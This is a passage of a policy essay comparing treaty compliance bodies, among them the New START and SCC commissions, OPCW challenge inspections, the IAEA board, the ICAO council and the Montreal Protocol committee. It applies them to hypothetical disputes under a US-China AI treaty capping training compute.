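New START gave the United States and Russia inspections, regular data exchanges and a commission to discuss problems. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The commission last met in October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites. It agreed to a commission session in Cairo that November, then called it off the day before it was due to start.

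In January 2023 the State Department formally accused Russia of non-compliance, partly for refusing to meet in the commission. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month and blamed Western support for Ukraine. Neither government complained of a technical problem that the commission could have solved. Both said they would keep to the numerical limits, but without inspections each had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

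When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the Bilateral Consultative Commission lost its legal basis and no successor was ready. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not formalised this. On the day the treaty expired, they agreed to reopen high-level military talks. Older arrangements also remained, including a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war and the risk reduction centres that exchange notifications about missile launches. These can help in an emergency, but they don't provide a forum for deciding whether a country has too many missiles, because no treaty limit remains.

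### Was secrecy worth it?

Sidney Graybeal, the first regular American commissioner, told the Senate in 1979 that privacy let the two sides clear up odd situations before outsiders concluded that a treaty was "coming unglued". He knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence had stopped the United States from raising a complaint. His successor, Robert Buchheim, agreed that confidentiality had made the exchanges franker. Both had reason to praise a body they had run, and they testified while the Carter administration was seeking votes for SALT II. Still, several disputed activities did stop, which supports their claim.

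The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* argues that Washington's inability to share more of its secret evidence also made it easier for Russia to deny the violation and harder for American allies to apply pressure. A commission cannot solve this problem, because it has no neutral member to examine secret evidence and tell everyone else whether it is convincing.

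Senator Gordon Humphrey attacked the first commission as slow and too accommodating. He complained that the Soviet Union began building some suspicious silos in 1970, but the United States did not question them until 1973 and took until 1977 to settle the matter by "accepting the Soviet position". Everard replies that the silos turned out to be launch-control posts, which the agreement did not limit, and that analysts needed time to establish this. He is right that accepting a true explanation is not a concession, but four years of discussion is still a long time, about as long as many cases take at the International Court of Justice.

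The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute supports two criticisms of the commission. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, thought it was the wrong tool. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* quotes him as saying that it was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that a complaint to the commission would bring a satisfactory response.

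Michael Krepon, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also warned that arms control had little future unless the superpowers found a way to resolve compliance problems. But he and Graybeal wanted to repair the commission, as the title of their paper, *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon 1988), shows. Their argument is stronger for small problems. In the 1970s both governments wanted to keep the SALT agreements and could give up a radar test or a shelter without losing much. Moscow had far more at stake in the Krasnoyarsk radar, and by 2022 Russia would not even meet.

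### What the United States and China already have

China and the United States have no bilateral treaty limiting their weapons, so they have never had a commission of this kind. Their closest equivalent is a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea, which provides for regular meetings between defence officials and for working groups. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, they held a special meeting about it that September. These talks cover how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and do not require either side to declare or limit any weapons.

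The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a standing body. A US-Chinese commission could copy the regular sessions and working groups of the maritime talks, but it would need engineers and intelligence officers as well as naval officers.

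The commission would also need protection from disputes about Taiwan. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and they did not resume until 2024. In July 2024 China broke off separate talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI treaty could require the commission to meet on fixed dates whatever else was happening, but a government can ignore such a duty, as happened under New START.

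### The measurement dispute in a US-Chinese commission

Suppose State A and State B are China and the United States, in either order. State B's commissioner asks for a special session and says that State A's run appears to have exceeded the cap. The commissioners pass the question to a working group of engineers, who quickly find that the answer depends on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieved.

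State A could settle this by showing its data-centre logs, but State B's engineers in the working group would see them. The American and Soviet delegations faced this problem less often because they argued mainly about things visible to satellites. The Americans once showed the Soviets before-and-after photographs of a missile-defence site, but they had already dismantled it.

The engineers might compromise on 35%, halfway between the two estimates. That would give 9.1 × 10^25 operations and put the run under the cap. State B would have given up its case, and nobody would know the true figure.

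A rule for future runs looks more promising. The commission could agree to assume 40% utilisation unless the operator proves a lower figure. On the same 30,000 chips, a run would then reach the cap after

10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40) = 8.33 million seconds, or about 96 days.

Inspectors could check the number of chips and the length of a run without reading the logs. State A would shorten its next run by four days and admit nothing about the last one, much as the United States shrank its silo shelters without admitting a breach. State A would also keep its disputed model, which State B might accept if it cares mostly about future runs.

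### The hidden data centre in a US-Chinese commission

State B could raise the hidden data centre as an ambiguous situation and ask what a particular building is for, without explaining how it found the building. If State A decides that the secret is no longer worth keeping, it can add the building to its inventory and blame a clerical error, which makes backing down easier than it would be under most other procedures.

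But the question also warns State A that State B has found the site. The Soviet Union could not move its large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but State A could remove its chips by lorry and leave State B with photographs of an empty hall. Graybeal warned in 1979 against letting the other side use the commission to learn what American intelligence knew. State A could use the commission this way by denying everything and asking for proof.

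State A would also benefit from delay. A single hall of 5,000 chips running at 40% utilisation would take about 19 months to reach the cap. More than six years passed between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and Moscow's admission, long enough for almost four runs of that length.

State B could ask State A to shut the building down while they talk, as Ellis asked the Soviet Union to stop construction, but State A could refuse. If the treaty allows challenge inspections, State B would do better to request one before raising the issue in the commission, so that inspectors arrive while the chips are still there.

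## Councils of states that rule on compliance

A consultative commission cannot break a deadlock between the accuser and the accused, because nobody else has a vote. Some treaties give other governments a vote by having the parties elect a council of states, which can find a party in breach. A technical secretariat of inspectors and other specialists reports to the council. The council's members are governments, not independent judges, and their delegates follow instructions from home.

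The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure of this kind. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has run it since the convention took effect in 1997. All 193 parties meet once a year in a Conference, and 41 of them sit on the Executive Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. An important council decision normally needs two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one by voting against it or abstaining.

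### From a question to an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other party must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the doubt. The first party can also send its request through the Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. The other party again has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours.

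If the reply is inadequate, the state that raised the question can have the council ask again. The council may then tell the OPCW's Director-General to set up a group of experts to study the available data. If that state is still dissatisfied, it can demand a special session of the council. It can also seek a special session of the Conference once 60 days have passed since its first request to the council, or sooner if the matter is urgent. A special session of the Conference needs the support of a third of the parties. Both bodies can recommend measures.

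None of these steps provides access to a site, but a party can also request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control, without first asking for clarification. It sends the request to the council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection after receiving the request. To do so, three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, must vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part, so if both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

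The accused state must give the inspectors enough access to establish the facts, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors' report goes to every party. The council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

If the council finds a problem, it can ask the party to correct it by a set date. If the party fails to do so, Article XII allows the Conference to restrict or suspend its rights under the convention on the council's recommendation. Where a breach seriously damages the convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, to the parties. It must refer particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and the council can refer urgent ones directly.

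### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No party had requested a challenge inspection by late 2026, although the OPCW trains for them and the parties have repeatedly instructed it to stay ready (OPCW, 2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory". Explanations for the lack of requests are partly guesswork, because governments rarely explain why they did not do something.

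One likely reason states avoid requesting inspections of each other is that finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology, which it did not get. An accuser may also expose its intelligence sources, and it risks the accused state requesting an inspection in return.

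Governments have also had easier options than a challenge inspection. In Syria, OPCW teams were already working under other arrangements, so a challenge inspection would have added less. Against Russia, member states had used only diplomatic statements, exclusion from a leading role on the council, and formal requests for clarification, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. No challenge inspection has taken place in almost thirty years, so requesting the first would look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes it harder for any state to make that request.

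Challenge inspections might deter cheating even if no state has requested one, since a violator cannot be sure that no state ever will. But the deterrent must weaken as years pass without a request. American law weakens it further by letting the President refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain.

### Questions that Russia answered on time

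Requests for clarification are more common. In 2021, 45 parties asked Russia four questions about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *Statement by the Delegation of the United Kingdom* (2021) shows that Britain was still pressing the matter almost two months later at the OPCW's annual Conference.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) concluded that poisoning was very probably the cause of death.

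On 5 March 2026 the five governments asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia, and the council's chairperson forwarded the request that day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied on 13 March, within its 10-day deadline. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, it had already dismissed the accusation as "absurd insinuations" and argued that the convention does not cover epibatidine. Britain says the Director-General has confirmed that the convention does cover it. France wrote to the council again in May, and in July Russia's delegate still maintained that his country gives all its explanations on time.

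The 10-day limit works well at getting a government to reply, but a flat denial is enough to meet it. The accusers can then keep asking, request an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection two years after the death would have been of doubtful use, since the best evidence was already in European laboratories.

### How the United States and Russia missed their deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries ten years to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed extensions of up to five more, which made 29 April 2012 the final deadline. By the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90% of its roughly 28,000 tons and Russia 60% of its roughly 40,000. Neither country was hiding anything, and the United States had warned in 2006 that it did not expect to finish in time.

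*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), whose author took part in negotiating the convention, describes how the parties dealt with the missed deadlines. They considered changing the treaty or using Article XII, but the Conference instead relied on its general power to decide any matter within the convention's scope.

In December 2011, the Chemical Weapons Convention's Conference of the States Parties told Russia, the United States and Libya to finish destroying their chemical weapons as soon as possible. Civil war had interrupted the work in Libya. Each state had to submit a plan with a completion date, report its progress, receive visitors from the convention's Executive Council and keep paying for its own destruction work.

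The governments adopted the decision by 101 votes to 1, without stating that anyone had broken the convention or would do so. Iran cast the only vote against, objecting that they should have recognised a case of non-compliance and reported it to the United Nations.

Russia planned to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons in December 2015 but finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, two months earlier than planned. By August 2025 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

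Iran had a fair legal point, but it is hard to see what a formal finding would have achieved. Both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons, inspectors could watch them do it, and no penalty would have sped up the destruction. The same approach would suit the late declaration case, in which State C admits that it lacks the staff to compile its chip inventory. A council could set a new date and ask for progress reports. This would work much less well with a government that benefits from the delay.

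The council treated Japan similarly over chemical weapons that its army left in China during the Second World War. Japan missed the 2012 deadline, and the council endorsed a plan that Japan and China had drawn up together. The work was still unfinished in March 2026, when the council urged Japan to complete it as early as possible.

### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under heavy international pressure in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020) points out that the convention assumes countries willing to join will also be willing to comply, and Syria was not a willing member. It handed over the chemicals it had declared, but chemical attacks continued.

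At first the OPCW could only establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A joint team with the United Nations could name the user, but Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council in late 2017. In June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name users itself. Russia still rejects this, and its delegate told the council in 2025 that identifying those responsible "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention", according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025).

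The change mattered because a council can hardly make demands of a government if no one has identified the government that used the weapon. In April 2020 the new investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

That July the council voted by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to condemn the attacks and give Syria 90 days to act. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Two fewer votes in favour would have defeated the decision. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, lists what the council demanded:

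- Syria had to declare the facilities and munitions connected with the Ltamenah attacks.
- It had to disclose any chemical weapons it still possessed.
- It had to correct the gaps in its original declaration of 2013.

Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference used Article XII for the first time, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Syria lost its rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. It could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. Losing these rights was unlikely to sway a government that had used sarin on its own people, and Bashar al-Assad's government never complied.

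Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and records to inspectors. In June 2026 the authorities added previously undeclared weapons and storage sites to Syria's 2013 declaration, confirming the inspectors' long-held suspicions. On 9 July the council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors.

The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete everything the council had demanded, and 19 of the inspectors' 26 questions were still open. The Conference had removed this obstacle in November 2025 by allowing the council to take account of progress. Rewarding cooperation before the work was complete is sensible if the new government keeps cooperating, but the council gave up some of its leverage by doing so.

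By September 2026 Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such work there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The main obstacle now is money. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work in Syria. A large contributor can therefore weaken a compliance body by withholding money, even without winning a vote.

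### Biological weapons complaints

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can address compliance concerns only through consultations under Article V and complaints to the Security Council under Article VI. The convention has no inspectors or elected council.

In 1997 Cuba called the first formal consultative meeting. It alleged that an American crop-spraying plane had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States answered that the pilot had only released smoke to signal the plane's position to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva that August, and a British diplomat chaired the follow-up. They could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. Nobody had authority to collect samples or question the pilot.

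Russia called another meeting in September 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American funding. It alleged a secret weapons programme, but Ukraine and the United States said the laboratories did ordinary public health work. The meeting ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council's 15 members investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

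Most governments found the Russian allegations unconvincing, and ten abstained on a request to investigate them, which suggests that many did not want to be involved. But the vote could not establish that the allegations were false. An inspectorate that both sides trusted might have done so. It would have been useful to Ukraine and, if Russia was sincere, to Russia too.

### The finding against Iran in June 2025

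The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspectors and a 35-member council, the Board of Governors. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote.

The finding relied on a report in which the agency's staff concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites and had not explained traces of uranium there. Much of the undeclared activity dated from the early 2000s or before. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days after the vote that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

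The board needs only a majority of the members voting for or against. Under the OPCW's rule of two thirds of all members, the finding would have failed, because it needed 24 votes and fell five short.

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new uranium enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next morning, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. In early July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country. They could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September.

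A council that names a violator cannot control what other governments do with the finding. Israel attacked Iran after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext. Israel had been preparing for months and would probably have attacked anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the board for the war. But inspectors knew much less about Iran's uranium after the finding than before it.

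### The ruling on flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization's council comes closer to a court. The 1944 Chicago Convention allows it to decide disputes between parties, and a party may not vote on its own dispute. In 2022, Australia and the Netherlands complained to the council about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile had brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. They argued that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

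Russia withdrew from the proceedings in June 2024. On 12 May 2025 the council upheld the claim, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between states. An international criminal investigation and a Dutch court had already traced the missile launcher to a Russian brigade, so the council did not have to establish the facts from scratch.

Russia appealed the council's ruling to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends a ruling of this kind until the Court decides. The states that accepted a council of governments in 1944 also accepted appeals to a court, so a respondent that distrusts the council's politics can take its case to judges. Appeals also add delay. The council ruled almost eleven years after the crash, and the appeal could take several more.

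### Who votes, and on what evidence

Inspectors establish the facts, and governments then decide whether those facts amount to a breach and whether to declare one. The inspectors' work is mostly technical, since whether a sample contains sarin or a site has traces of uranium does not depend on anyone's foreign policy. Supporters of these councils often describe the councils' findings as technical too, but the governments' decisions can depend on foreign policy.

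| Body | Who votes | Votes needed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 governments | 28 | Can demand action and recommend that the Conference suspend rights |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 governments | A majority of those voting for or against | Can demand action and report the state to the Security Council |
| Civil aviation council (2025) | 36 governments, except parties to the dispute | A majority of members | A ruling on the claim, open to appeal |
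| UN Security Council, for biological weapons complaints | 15 governments | Nine, with no veto | Can order an investigation |

The facts about the American and Russian stockpiles were beyond dispute, but the OPCW's members chose not to declare a breach. The IAEA's board made a similar choice in 2004, after South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. A year later, it found Iran non-compliant. Iran had hidden far more for far longer, which is a good reason to treat it differently, but South Korea was also an American ally that had cooperated quickly.

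Governments disagree about whether a council should rule on compliance at all. According to *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines*, some developing countries wanted an international body to rule on violations, while the United States wanted each party to judge for itself. The negotiators compromised by having the council "address any concerns" about whether a breach has occurred, and lawyers still disagree about whether that wording lets the council decide or leaves the judgment to each party.

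The membership is political as well. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the OPCW's council, receiving 46 votes, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026). Britain had argued the year before, in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, that a state in breach should not help decide how the convention works. Russia's delegate complained that a single political bloc now holds more than a third of the seats, according to Telyashev's *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026). If the delegate is right, that bloc can stop any important decision but needs the support of many other governments to pass one.

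That requirement gives a finding some of its value, because 28 governments are harder to dismiss as one rival's friends. The 29 votes against Syria came from several continents. Still, a finding by vote mostly measures how many governments are willing to accuse another in public. China and the United States would each have allies and trading partners on an AI council, and many of them would prefer to abstain.

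### The hidden data centre before a council

Suppose the AI treaty copies the chemical weapons procedure, as some draft agreements do, and State B's satellites find State A's undeclared hall of 5,000 chips. Asking for clarification first would give State A about 12 days to empty the hall, so State B requests a challenge inspection at once.

State B must name the site and give its reasons, and 41 governments will see both. It could cite commercial satellite pictures of power lines and cooling equipment and withhold its secret evidence. State A would need 31 votes within 12 hours to stop the inspection, and even a powerful government would struggle to get them.

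Time is a bigger problem. Under the convention's inspection rules, the accused state may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. With the minimum 12 hours' notice, State A would have up to five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Before then it could drive away many of the chips, since the whole hall contains only 625 servers if each holds eight.

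Chemical weapons leave residues that a laboratory can detect long afterwards, but chips that have been removed leave only empty racks. Inspectors who found a hall with a huge power supply and no computers would be suspicious but could not prove how many chips had been there. An AI treaty would need to give inspectors much faster access, or forbid removing anything from the site once the accused state has received notice.

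If the chips are still there, the inspectors can prove the breach by counting them. State B then no longer needs its secret evidence, because every party will receive the inspectors' report. The inspection rules let the accused state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Neither measure would hide 5,000 undeclared chips, provided inspectors could still count them. But logging off would stop the inspectors from learning whether State A had used the chips for a training run above the cap, because they would need the records for that.

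State A might refuse to let the inspectors in. Refusal would itself be a breach, and other governments could condemn it more easily than a suspected violation based on a disputed photograph. The council would then need 28 votes to demand access, so 14 members could block the demand by voting no or abstaining. If the demand passed and State A ignored it, the Conference could suspend State A's voting rights under the treaty, but State A would still have the hall. If State A were China or the United States, it could veto any action by the Security Council.

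## Facilitative compliance committees in environmental treaties

Several environmental treaties have standing committees that deal with parties that fail to meet their obligations. The committee asks why a party has fallen short, helps it plan a return to compliance, and can help direct funding to it. By contrast, when the United States and Russia missed their deadline for destroying chemical weapons, other governments improvised a new timetable and asked for progress reports.

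Most of these committees are modeled on that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty also covers halons, used in fire extinguishers, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. Since 2016 it has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

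### How the Montreal procedure works

Governments agreed on the procedure in Copenhagen in 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Under the revised text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can start in three ways:

- Another party can write to the treaty's secretariat with supporting evidence. The secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the accused party normally has three months to reply.
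- The secretariat can ask for an explanation if it notices a possible breach while preparing its reports. If it gets no answer, or cannot settle the matter informally, it tells the committee.
- A party can report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply fully despite its best efforts. It has to explain the circumstances.

The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten parties elected for two years and normally meets twice a year. The committee tries to establish the facts and causes of the case and find an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. Parties involved in a case cannot help write the recommendations on it. The committee publishes its report but leaves out anything it received in confidence.

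The committee can only make recommendations. In 1991 the parties stipulated that they must always make the final decision on these, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also reserved the legal interpretation of the protocol for themselves, so a committee on this model could not settle the counting dispute.

A party in breach usually has to submit an action plan with yearly limits and new domestic rules. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, used 82% more HFCs in 2024 than the protocol allowed. It proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the other parties rejected that date as too late. In June 2026 it submitted a new plan, drawn up with United Nations help, to comply by 2027.

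The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three kinds of response the parties can choose from: assistance, such as money, training or technology; a caution; and the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the protocol, including those concerning trade and funding. In practice, the parties often combine assistance with a caution, so that a country keeps its funding while it follows its plan but knows that its rights and privileges may be suspended if it does not.

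### Russia in the 1990s

Russia was the procedure's first big test. In 1992 the country made about 10% of the world's ozone-depleting substances and supplied most of its neighbours. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and using halons by January 1994 and CFCs by January 1996. In May 1995, with the Russian economy in turmoil, the government warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine joined Russia in a common statement, which the committee treated as a self-report.

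That December, over Russian objections, the parties set the terms recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. They recommended international aid but made payment depend on Russia settling any questions about its reports with the committee. They let Russia keep exporting the chemicals to other former Soviet states, provided those states did not resell them.

At a 1996 meeting in Geneva, developing countries protested that the committee was too lenient with Russia over illegal trade. Down To Earth's *A bracketed meeting in Geneva* quotes an Indian delegate who called this "kid-glove treatment".

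Russia's use of CFCs fell by 41% in 1996, from 20,990 to 12,345 tonnes (all Russian figures here are weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone). Little of the aid had arrived by then, and many factories that used CFCs were failing anyway. But cheap supplies were still available, so the World Bank decided to pay the producers to close. Ten donor countries pledged $19 million at a meeting in Moscow in October 1998, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*.

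A month later the parties set out Russia's commitments in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. Russia promised to end production and consumption by 1 June 2000. The parties said they would treat Russia as a party in good standing while it kept to its plan, and warned that they would consider cutting off its trade in CFCs and halons if it did not.

Production stopped at the end of 2000, about six months late, and by mid-2001 the seven factories had lost the capacity to resume it. The closures cost $27 million, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), or less than a dollar for each kilogram the factories had made in their last year. Output that year was unusually high, however. It had doubled since 1998, perhaps because the producers were stockpiling before they closed.

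The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, spent about $52 million contributing to the closures and helping other factories switch to new chemicals. The World Bank called the outcome satisfactory but rated the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory.

The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) found that the closures had reduced illegal trade worldwide. It also found that Russia still used CFCs in medical sprays and its aerospace industry, under exemptions that the parties renewed each year, and that few Russian customs officers could recognise an illegal shipment. The procedure had secured the most important result, the end of large-scale production, although Russia's implementation remained incomplete.

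### The Multilateral Fund and trade restrictions

Russia got its money from the Global Environment Facility because it did not count as a developing country under the protocol. Developing countries have their own Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The Implementation Committee exchanges information with the fund, so a country that needs help to follow its action plan can usually get some. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), by October 2026 the fund had approved HFC plans for 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million, and almost all parties had met their first HFC targets.

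Donors are becoming less generous. The Ozone Secretariat announced that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million unspent from earlier periods. The protocol's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The protocol also bars its parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave countries that depended on imports a strong reason to join. Russia faced the threat of similar restrictions. Scholars disagree about whether the money or the threat of lost trade did more to secure compliance.

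### What the committee does now

The numbering in the Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* had passed 1,070 by late 2025. The number of separate cases is much lower because the committee returns to the same countries year after year. Kazakhstan agreed to its first plan in 2001 and was still following a later one, for different chemicals, in 2026.

Most of the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's work is routine. At its July 2026 meeting in Bangkok, it followed up on 11 parties, according to its *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Four of them, including Iceland, had missed the deadline for submitting their 2024 data, and only Armenia's was still outstanding. Zambia appeared to have used more HFCs than allowed because it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice.

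Israel had reported its own non-compliance. It used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, after lifting import limits for military and medical cooling systems during the war. By 2025 its consumption was down to 0.47 tonnes.

North Korea is the difficult case. It promised in 2020 to return to compliance by 2023, but that year it made 24.77 tonnes of HCFCs when it should have made none. It ignored repeated requests for an explanation. In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it, the first time they had suspended a party's privileges.

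The suspension probably has little effect, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021. North Korea answered that its plan had always depended on foreign aid, which UN Security Council sanctions prevented. The committee then went back to persuasion, asking the secretariat to find a reliable way of contacting the government, study what the sanctions allow, and consider an online workshop. The committee could gather information inside a country only if that country invited it, and a secretariat official knew of no case in which it had done so.

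Even this committee's membership can be politically disputed. In November 2025 the parties could not agree on who should hold an Eastern European seat, and the disagreement delayed the annual meeting, according to IISD. They needed an extraordinary meeting the following July to fill five of the ten seats.

### The CFC-11 emissions

The procedure depends on what countries report, and in 2018 scientists found that the reports were badly wrong. For years, countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues measured the gas in the atmosphere and calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, which meant that somebody was almost certainly making it again.

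That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because much of the world had no suitable station nearby.

China inspected more than a thousand companies, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

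The Implementation Committee had little to do with this success. No party filed a complaint against China, and the committee made no finding of non-compliance. The parties instead discussed the emissions at their general meetings and asked their scientific panels to investigate. The Multilateral Fund, which had earlier agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, pressed for better monitoring.

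The lack of an accusation may have made it easier for China to cooperate. China also had little reason to protect the small firms responsible, which were breaking Chinese law to save money. But the episode does not show what the committee would do if a government disputed the measurements.

A similar gap has since appeared for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. The atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

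### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave industrialised countries binding emission limits for 2008 to 2012. Its compliance committee had two branches of ten members each, who served as individuals rather than as government delegates. The facilitative branch gave advice. The enforcement branch could find a country in breach and apply fixed consequences.

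A country that exceeded its emissions limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. It would also have to submit an action plan, and it could not sell emission permits in the meantime.

The facilitative branch achieved little. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of the developing countries, asked it to consider 15 parties that had not submitted a progress report, but its members could not agree on what to do about most of them.

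The enforcement branch did better with emissions accounting. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because the Greek system for estimating emissions did not meet the rules. Greece fixed the system and regained its trading rights that November. A penalty can therefore also work when a country lacks capacity, at least if the country can afford to fix the problem.

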